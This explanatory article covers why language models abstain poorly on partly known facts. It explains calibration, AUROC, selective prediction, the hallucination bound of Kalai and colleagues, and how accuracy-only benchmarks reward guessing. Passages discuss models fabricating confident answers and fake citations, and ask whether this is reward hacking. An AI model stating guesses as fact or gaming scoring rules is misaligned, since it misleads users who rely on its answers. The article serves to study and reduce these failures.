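# Why partial knowledge makes it hard for language models to abstain

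## What abstention, calibration and partial knowledge mean

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. When someone asks it a factual question, it can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or decline, for example by saying "I don't know". Researchers call declining to answer "abstention", and it helps only if the model declines questions it would otherwise answer incorrectly.

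One hypothesis is that a model abstains least reliably on topics it partly knows. A model could answer every question on a topic it knew completely and decline every question on a topic it knew nothing about. With partial knowledge, it has to determine for each question whether it knows the answer.

### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. Nobody labels the statements in this text true or false. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement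 learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Language models learn most facts during pretraining, which adjusts the probabilities they assign to possible continuations of a text. Many documents give Einstein's date of birth, so training repeatedly raises the probability of that date until it is far more likely than the alternatives. A private person's date of birth may appear only once, in an obituary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between country capitals, which models rarely get wrong because training text repeats them, and one-off details, which lead to errors that pretraining cannot avoid.

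Weak learning can also leave a model with partial knowledge of a fact. The model might give the right date 40% of the probability and spread the rest over other dates. Because chatbots usually pick words with some randomness, the same question can then get the right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it reliably produces the fact when asked.

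### Abstention and hallucination

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It sorts the reasons for abstaining by whether the problem lies in the question (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), in the model's knowledge, or in a conflict with human values, such as a request for something dangerous. Only the model's knowledge matters for the hypothesis. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon, for example, may know the answer.

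Studies differ on whether a hedged answer, such as "probably 12 March, though I'm not certain", counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, uses a second language model to judge each response, with instructions that list expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. OpenAI's blog post uses the word only for responses that give no specific answer, so under its definition the same reply would count as an answer, right or wrong. Abstention rates from two studies are hard to compare unless both used the same rule.

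A hallucination, or fabrication, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn. The paper separates such errors, which contradict the outside world, from errors that contradict the user's prompt, like miscounting the letters in a word the user typed. Gaps in knowledge produce the first kind.

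The words "presents as fact" matter because they exclude hedged errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues for treating only confident errors as hallucinations. It considers a wrong answer with a suitable hedge to be a hypothesis for the user to check. A model could exploit this definition by hedging every answer, but the paper rejects that approach because a uniform hedge doesn't help the user judge any particular answer.

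### Calibration and discrimination

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs a confidence signal, which is any number that estimates the chance that an answer is right. The signal can come from the model's word probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers, a percentage it states, or its internal state.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. Formally, calibration means that P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

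Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Calibration does not guarantee it. An invented example of ten answers, six right and four wrong, shows this with three possible signals.

| Answer | Result | Flat signal | Rough signal | Inflated signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
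| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The flat signal, an example Yona and colleagues also use, is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 0.6 and 60% of the answers are right. But every answer gets the same score, so the signal is useless for deciding which questions to answer. The rough signal is also calibrated, since four of the five answers at 0.8 are right and two of the five at 0.4 are, and it does help with that decision. The inflated signal is badly calibrated, because every answer at 0.7 is wrong, but a threshold of 0.8 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

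Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated signal follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap from the diagonal may come from only a few answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. With n answers in bins B₁ to B_M, where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the average confidence there, Guo and colleagues write it as

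ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The flat and rough signals both have an ECE of 0. For the inflated signal, six answers have a gap of 0.1 and four have a gap of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. The inflated signal has the worst ECE of the three, even though it is the best for choosing which questions to answer.

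ECE can also hide poor calibration on one group of questions, because it averages over all of them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model whose ECE in Portuguese was 0.045 overall and 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Some of that difference is an artefact, since ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Still, a model could look well calibrated over a whole test while its confidence was far off on questions about which it has only partial knowledge.

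The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The flat signal ties on all 24 and scores 0.5, while the inflated signal wins all 24 and scores 1. The rough signal wins 12, ties 10 and loses 2, so it scores 17/24, or about 0.71.

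That middling figure is fairly close to real performance. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers when a confidence signal is above a threshold and abstains when it is below. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the rough signal in the table and a threshold of 0.5, the model answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. With the flat signal, any threshold lets through either all ten answers, at a risk of 40%, or none.

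The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked on pattern recognition, where a machine assigns an input such as a printed character to a class, and let the machine reject inputs it could not place. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analyses Chow's rule, which accepts the most probable class only if its probability reaches a threshold. Of all rules with the same error rate, this one rejects the fewest inputs. The guarantee assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. A language model has only estimates, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates.

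El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and recording risk and coverage at each value produces the curve. With a useful signal, risk falls as coverage shrinks. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect ordering that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model would get 60% of all questions right, perfect ordering keeps risk at zero until coverage reaches 60%. Higher coverage requires accepting wrong answers, so at 80% coverage, accuracy can be at most 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

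Rabanser and Papernot also show why better calibration often fails to improve abstention. Common calibration methods rescale the model's confidence scores but rarely change the ranking of its answers. Rescaling makes the threshold a more meaningful number, which is useful, but at any given coverage the model answers nearly the same questions as before.

If a model's confidence scores only weakly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining to avoid errors also discards many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Getting errors down to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. Because these figures come from a simulation, they illustrate the size of the problem but will not carry over exactly to any given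 model.

OpenAI's post compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. In the terms above, coverage fell from 99% to 48%, and risk from about 76% to 54%. Because these are two different models, their results are not points on a single risk-coverage curve. They still show that a large amount of abstention can remove very few right answers, and that a model can decline half the questions and still get most of the rest wrong.

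### The claim, and two senses of partial knowledge

In its post, OpenAI states the hypothesis using an example about Māori, the Polynesian language of New Zealand. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline any question in the language, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence for each question. OpenAI uses the example to argue against the belief that only large models can avoid hallucination, but offers no experiment to support it.

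Suppose a model would get a share k of the questions on a topic right if it answered them all. Without any confidence signal, it can either answer everything and get 1 − k of the questions wrong, or decline everything and withhold the share k it would have got right. If both failures count equally, the better policy fails on whichever share is smaller, k or 1 − k. That share is zero when k is 0 or 1, and largest, at half of all questions, when k = 0.5. Discrimination between right and wrong answers can therefore prevent the most failures when k is near 0.5.

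Whether real models do that work badly is an empirical question. A model with an excellent signal would lose little at k = 0.5. A model that knows no Māori can decline to translate, but it may well invent a translation instead, particularly if its training rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues mention a system that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system could hold half the facts on a topic and still abstain correctly, because a lookup either finds an entry or does not. The hypothesis depends on language models having no test that reliable.

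"Partly knows" can also mean two things. A *partly known fact* is a single fact that the model recalls on some attempts and misses on others, like a date it gets right four times in ten. A *partly known subject* is a person, place or field about which the model knows some facts but not others. Māori, in OpenAI's example, is a partly known subject. A subject can be partly known even if no single fact about it is. For example, a model might reliably know a politician's party but not know the politician's birthday at all.

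Partly known facts and partly known subjects make abstention hard for different reasons. With a partly known fact, the model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so a signal computed from the question alone cannot separate the good attempts from the bad ones. At best, it can give the correct odds of a right answer, much as the flat signal does. Only a signal that also depends on the particular answer could do better. Inconsistent answers are not enough to show that a fact is partly known. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, all wrong, which looks more like plain ignorance. With a partly known subject, each fact might be either firmly present or wholly absent, in which case perfect abstention is possible in principle. The danger is that the model recognises the name and answers as though it had learned the fact.

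Researchers study partly known facts by asking a model each question many times and sorting the questions by how often it answers correctly. They study partly known subjects by comparing questions about people, places or fields on which the model has more or less knowledge. A result about one kind of partial knowledge is at most weak evidence about the other.

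## When answering pays and why guessing survives training

Whether a model should answer a question depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. (The letter k stood for a share of right answers above; from here on it is the penalty.) If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) on average. That is more than the 0 points for abstaining when

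q > k / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, with a penalty of 3 when it is more than 75% likely, and with a penalty of 9 when it is more than 90% likely. The penalty that produces a chosen threshold is k = t/(1 − t). This is the same kind of threshold as Chow's, with the penalty for an error now determining its value.

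School exams have used the rule for decades. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which until 2016 took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. That penalty puts the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess among five options is right. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of being right and would gain on average by guessing.

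### What one policy for a whole subject costs

The earlier comparison between answering every question on a subject and declining them all counted both kinds of failure equally. Simple arithmetic (an illustration, not a published result) shows how the comparison changes when a wrong answer loses k points.

Say the model knows a share p of the facts on a subject for certain and would get all the others wrong. If it chose perfectly, fact by fact, it would earn p points per question. Always answering earns p − k(1 − p), which falls short of perfect choice by k(1 − p). Always abstaining earns nothing and falls short by p. The better of the two blanket policies therefore falls short by

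min(p, k(1 − p))

The first term rises with p and the second falls. They meet at p = k/(1 + k), which is t again, so a blanket policy costs most when the share of known facts equals the answering threshold. For k = 3, in points per question:

| Share known | Perfect choice | Always answer | Always abstain | Shortfall of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.80 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
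| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.06 |

When the penalty k for a wrong answer is 3, a model that knows three quarters of a subject gets nothing for its knowledge, whether it answers every question or abstains on all of them. A model that knows only 5% and always abstains also loses everything it could have earned, but that is very little. The subjects on which these policies lose the most depend on the penalty. The worst case is a half-known subject when k = 1, but when k = 9 it is a subject on which the model knows 90% of the facts, which most people would call good knowledge.

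Real models have some signal of which facts they know. An imperfect signal might mark 90% of the known facts as known, but also 20% of the unknown ones. If the model answers only the questions the signal marks, at k = 3 and p = 0.75 it scores 0.525 points per question, compared with zero without the signal. At p = 0.05 it scores −0.525, so it would do better to always abstain. At p = 0.98 it scores 0.87, slightly less than the 0.92 from answering everything. With these numbers, following the signal beats both always answering and always abstaining only when p is between 0.40 and 0.96.

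The result depends on the models' judgement when subjects are partly known, while a crude policy does nearly as well on other subjects. The arithmetic does not show that models judge partly known subjects worse, because the signal was equally good in all three cases.

### Close calls on a single fact

Partly known facts support the opposite conclusion. The average gain from answering, q − k(1 − q), equals (1 + k)(q − t). Answering when the model should abstain, or abstaining when it should answer, therefore lowers the average score by (1 + k) times the distance between q and t.

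With k = 3, answering a question with a 70% chance of being right is a mistake, but it loses only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points on average. Answering with a 10% chance loses 2.6. If the model's estimate of q is never off by more than 0.1, the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold only for facts whose true q is within 0.1 of it, and no such mistake lowers the expected score by more than 0.4 points. Small errors in the estimate are enough to cause mistakes near the threshold, so these mistakes will be frequent, but each will lose few points on average.

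Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model can gain by choosing when to answer. A model might be able to answer 75% of questions correctly on each of two subjects. On the first, it firmly knows three quarters of the facts and lacks the rest, so at k = 3 it scores 0.75 points per question if it chooses well. On the second, it has a 75% chance on every fact, so answering and abstaining both average zero. Choosing between them then adds nothing, unless the signal can separate good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

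The most damaging mistakes are large errors in confidence, such as being 90% confident about a fact the model has not learned at all. A partly known subject creates many opportunities for such errors because many of the missing facts are closely related to known ones.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

Models guess even when, under the rule, they should abstain. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech offer an explanation in a September 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. The explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about the stages that follow, which researchers call post-training.

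The argument about pretraining compares writing statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Errors usually far outnumber valid statements: for each person there is one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem then states

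err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items the model labels wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in its training text.

The proof handles the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. If the model labels a false statement valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the model labels true statements invalid, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, but they still make up some share of the training text. When δ is small, about the same share of the model's output must also fall at or below this cut-off. True statements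 can account for very little of that output, because there are few of them and each has such a low probability, so the rest must be errors.

If a person never appears in the training text and the model can't answer "I don't know", the best it can do is give each possible birthday a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is right about all the false items and wrong about all the true ones, so err_iiv is one half. With δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. A model that guesses evenly is wrong 364 times in 365, so the bound is almost exact here.

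The theorem is useful only if δ is small, and the paper argues that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. If a trained model produced statements above the cut-off too often, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so the loss could not yet be at a minimum. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has magnitude δ, so δ is zero at any local minimum. This is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single cut-off and even a model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it.

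### Counting the facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala linked hallucination to facts that occur exactly once in the training data in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The newer work derives that link from the theorem above and extends it to models that receive questions and can abstain.

It uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Imagine ten birthday statements in a text: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two strangers. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears once, so Turing's estimate is that the next statement has a 20% chance of concerning someone who has not appeared yet. OpenAI's preprint calls this fraction the singleton rate, sr, leaving abstentions out of the count. With N training examples, and a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

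err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong or more. The correction terms shrink slowly, though. With ten billion examples and δ = 0 the bound is about 19%. With a million it drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand it falls below zero and tells us nothing.

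In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, the errors come from facts the model never saw in training. The bound would hold even if the model memorised every fact it saw, including those it saw only once. The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many facts were never seen. The same proof describes a learner that nearly reaches the bound. This learner repeats what it has seen and, on unseen questions, abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random.

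So the theorem is of little use for partly known facts. It does apply to the missing facts within a partly known subject, but the error it predicts keeps growing with the share of unseen facts, with no peak in the middle. The peak in the blanket-policy arithmetic comes from the choice to answer or abstain, which a pretrained model makes only by imitating its training text.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. The training text contains no errors, and training and test questions come from the same distribution. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. OpenAI's post illustrates this last condition with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm could label them with the pet's birthday. The authors note that errors in the text, or several ways of phrasing a fact,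 would tend to make matters worse. The independence assumption, however, can make the bound too pessimistic. A person's name is a clue to their nationality, for example, and a model can use such clues on people it has never read about. The bound covers only arbitrary facts, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the 2024 theory already separated these from systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules.

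Experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. The same 2026 paper reports that simulations by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns produced more hallucination when the training data contained more novelty, as the theory predicts. But when Miao and Kearns (2025) tried treating the bound as an equation and fitting its coefficients, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Counting the facts that appear only once in a corpus is therefore not enough to predict a model's hallucination rate.

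### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, works through this case. Such a model labels nearly every true statement invalid, so twice its labelling error is close to 1. But it puts all its output on one phrase that is rare in the training text, so δ is also close to 1, and the bound falls to about zero. The bound would also fall for a model that only repeated sentences from its training text, because it would never produce the true statements that the text lacks.

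The theorem therefore implies that a model must either make false statements or fail to match the training text. Developers can choose the mismatch. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

This mismatch can be large even when a model is calibrated in the everyday sense that its confidence matches its accuracy. A model could estimate its chances of being right perfectly, abstain whenever they fell below 75%, and still have a large δ, because people writing on the internet seldom say that they don't know a stranger's birthday. The claim that calibrated models must hallucinate holds for models that imitate text, but it isn't a reason to avoid using well-calibrated confidence to decide when to abstain.

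Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is to blame for hallucination. They work in the 2024 framework, which covers only statements, not questions, and assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They study "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Within the framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. On this account, giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. Abstaining is consistent with that, provided that "I don't know" appears somewhere in the training data and so does not count as new. However, the results depend heavily on the assumption about unseen statements,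 which fails for a model that can infer new truths from old ones.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Developers could teach abstention during post-training, but OpenAI's preprint argues that the field's tests encourage them to train models to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so both k and the threshold in the answering rule are 0. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. The preprint proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and may rate an honest "I don't know"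 below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Accuracy scoring also removes any reason for a model to tell facts it knows from facts it doesn't. With k = 0, the shortfall min(p, k(1 − p)) is zero for every p, so always answering is optimal on every subject, however patchy the model's knowledge. Access to a search engine does not change the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

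On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gets two more answers right per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes 49 more errors, so any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse their ranking. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, both below the 0 that a model would get by abstaining on every question.

This leaves open whether the incentive causes the behaviour. Benchmarks measure finished models, and OpenAI's post accepts that they do not directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that developers, wanting good scores, train models in ways that favour guessing. *Paper close reading* asks why, if post-training serves benchmark scores, leading models hallucinate less while their scores keep rising. Its author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for Kalai's birthday, and both declined to give a date. DeepSeek's default model still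 gave a wrong date three times in a row, though it abstained when the prompt offered that option. Leading models may hallucinate less partly because they know more and so have less to guess about, but that cannot explain why they decline a question that earlier models would have guessed at. The SimpleQA figures suggest that developers accept some loss of accuracy to get abstention, so the incentive looks like one pressure among several.

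The post also proposes a different cause. The people or programs that score answers during training have limited knowledge, so they can mistake a plausible falsehood for a correct answer. Training would then reward fabrication even if every benchmark penalised errors. The post's author had read only the preprint's abstract and introduction, and acknowledged that the rest might answer these points. The preprint does discuss false statements in the training text, but its account of post-training assumes a grader that recognises correct answers.

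Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that in the theory, both missing knowledge and bad incentives are causes, but no experiment separates them. The study tried to separate them with 900 requests about law, medicine and science. Some concerned well-known works, others concerned real but obscure ones, and the rest had no correct citation. A model probably can't produce a correct citation for either of the last two groups, so a difference between them would point to incentives. Across twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not, on average, in the others.

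This result is consistent with training that rewards answers for looking well supported. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect, but the effect still did not appear when adding three more models raised that chance to 83%. Models that have simply learned to follow instructions might also produce citations whenever asked. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

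### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy in OpenAI's preprint is to state the scoring rule in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, such as 75%, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0 is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring, and the question can then ask for a best guess.

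Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in hallucination research. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" adds that tests should state the penalty, and that existing benchmarks should adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score best under one choice of penalty and a bold model under another, and developers can argue endlessly about which choice is fair. If it is stated, one model can score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. The paper calls this behavioural calibration, and experiments are needed to show whether current models achieve it. It proposes changing the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other scoreboards reward guessing.

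The lecture that Horokh and Rizzo recorded included a small case study of a simple fix, which is to ask a model the same question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, with four models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered both the hallucination rate and accuracy. The fix raised the models' net score when the prompt stated the scoring rule and lowered it when the prompt left the rule out. Adopting the fix would make a developer look worse on a conventional scoreboard.

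Choosing the penalty remains difficult. Horokh and Rizzo note that in 2026 Anthropic scored right answers +1, wrong ones −1 and abstentions 0, which still makes guessing worthwhile for any model that is right more than half the time. A wrong birthday is harmless in small talk but dangerous when a hospital uses it to identify a patient, so no single penalty suits both. The preprint describes penalties matched to real harm as impractical for a general benchmark, and instead proposes thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but visible to the model.

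## Sorting questions by how well a model knows them

To test the hypothesis, researchers must first sort facts by whether a model knows, partly knows or does not know them, then compare its behaviour across the three groups. The most direct way to sort them is to ask the model each question many times and count the right answers. Methods that need less computation use a proxy for knowledge, such as how often people look up the subject on Wikipedia.

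### Counting right answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted more than 80,000 questions about people, places and works, each with one right answer. Their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, had no training in following instructions, so they placed four solved examples of the same kind before each question. The procedure has four steps:

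1. Write ten prompts for the question, each with different solved examples.
2. Collect one "greedy" answer per prompt, for which the model always takes the most probable next word.
3. Collect 16 more answers per prompt with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature sets the amount of randomness, and 0 gives the greedy answer.)
4. Compare all 170 answers with the right one, accepting only exact matches.

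Let G be the share of the ten greedy answers that are right, and S the share of the 160 sampled answers that are right. The categories are:

| Category | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | every greedy answer is right |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < G < 1 | some greedy answers are right |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0 and S > 0 | only sampled answers are ever right |
| Unknown | G = 0 and S = 0 | no answer is right |

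Suppose a model is asked where Ilse Marwick, an invented painter, was born, and the right answer is Graz. Its greedy answer is Graz under three of the ten prompts and Vienna under the other seven, so G is 0.3 and the question is MaybeKnown. Of its 160 sampled answers, 41 are Graz. If the samples stayed the same but all ten greedy answers were Vienna, the question would be WeaklyKnown.

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together correspond to partly known facts. They made up 23% and 17% of the questions, against 24% HighlyKnown and 36% Unknown.

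Labels from different studies are not interchangeable. *When to Trust Context* (2025) reuses the category names but takes 32 samples, calling a fact HighlyKnown if at least 85% are right and WeaklyKnown if some but fewer than 30% are. The Marwick question, with 26% of samples right, would be WeaklyKnown by that rule. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) use a single greedy answer because it is fast and reproducible. They call the result, which has no middle group, a heuristic.

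The number of answers sampled per question also affects how many facts look partly known. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took one greedy and five sampled answers per question from each of three open models, and only 3% to 5% of questions got both right and wrong answers. It used different models and questions from the 2024 study, which may explain part of the gap, but six answers are also too few to identify many partly known facts. If attempts are independent, a model that gets a fact right one time in ten has a 53% chance of getting it wrong all six times. The chance of six right answers is the same for a fact it gets right nine times in ten.

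Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by changing the prompt, temperature, answer length and number of samples. On average, 92% to 94% of labels agreed between settings, but this fell to about 80% between prompts with and without solved examples. This agreement is weak evidence about the middle group, because if 5% of questions fall in that group under each of two settings, the settings could have no middle questions in common and still agree on 90% of labels.

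Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, sampled eight answers to each question and counted the question as passed if more than half were right. When they redrew the samples, the overall share of questions that passed changed by at most about half a percentage point. Results for individual questions are less stable. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time would fail in 41% of runs.

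### Popularity and other stand-ins

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so many researchers sort questions by the popularity of their subjects instead, on the assumption that popular subjects appear more often in training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared Wikipedia page views with the probability that 22 models gave to each name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore a reasonable measure of a model's familiarity with a name and can help to find partly known subjects, but they do not show which facts about a subject the model knows. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 5% of questions about the least viewed subjects and 52% about the most viewed, so labelling every question about the most viewed subjects "known" would mislabel nearly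 half of them.

The link between a subject's popularity and a model's knowledge of it can also differ between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts for the least popular subjects and 47% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were right fell from 69% to 62%. Both shares rose with popularity for DeepSeek V3.2, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout.

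Link centrality counts connections in a network of facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) uses the number of facts that point to the *answer*. This count can be misleading for either sense of partial knowledge. A question about the birthplace of an obscure poet born in Paris gets a high score because Paris has many links, even if the model has never encountered the poet. A popular answer is also easier to guess.

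*KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links and page length into one measure, then adjusts it by type of entity, such as fictional characters. It bases those adjustments on scores on the questions themselves. This may predict difficulty better, but it makes the measure partly circular as a test of whether popularity affects accuracy.

Counting how often a question's subject and answer appear together in the training text tracks a single fact more closely than counting either word alone. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which software had labelled mentions of people, places and things. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, and link phrases such as "the team" to the right name, which a plain word search would miss. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity,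 was 7.4% overall and 66% where subject and answer often appeared together. A moderate count suggests that a model partly knows the fact, but two names can appear in the same passage without the passage stating the fact. The method also requires access to the training text, which developers of leading models rarely give.

A model cannot have learned the answers to questions about invented names. These questions are useful as a wholly unknown comparison group, but they capture neither sense of partial knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues decided against invented facts partly because most new facts concern subjects the model already recognises. An invented fact about a real person may also contradict something the model knows. Obscure real names avoid that contradiction, but the model may know a few facts about them, so researchers still need to sample its answers to each question.

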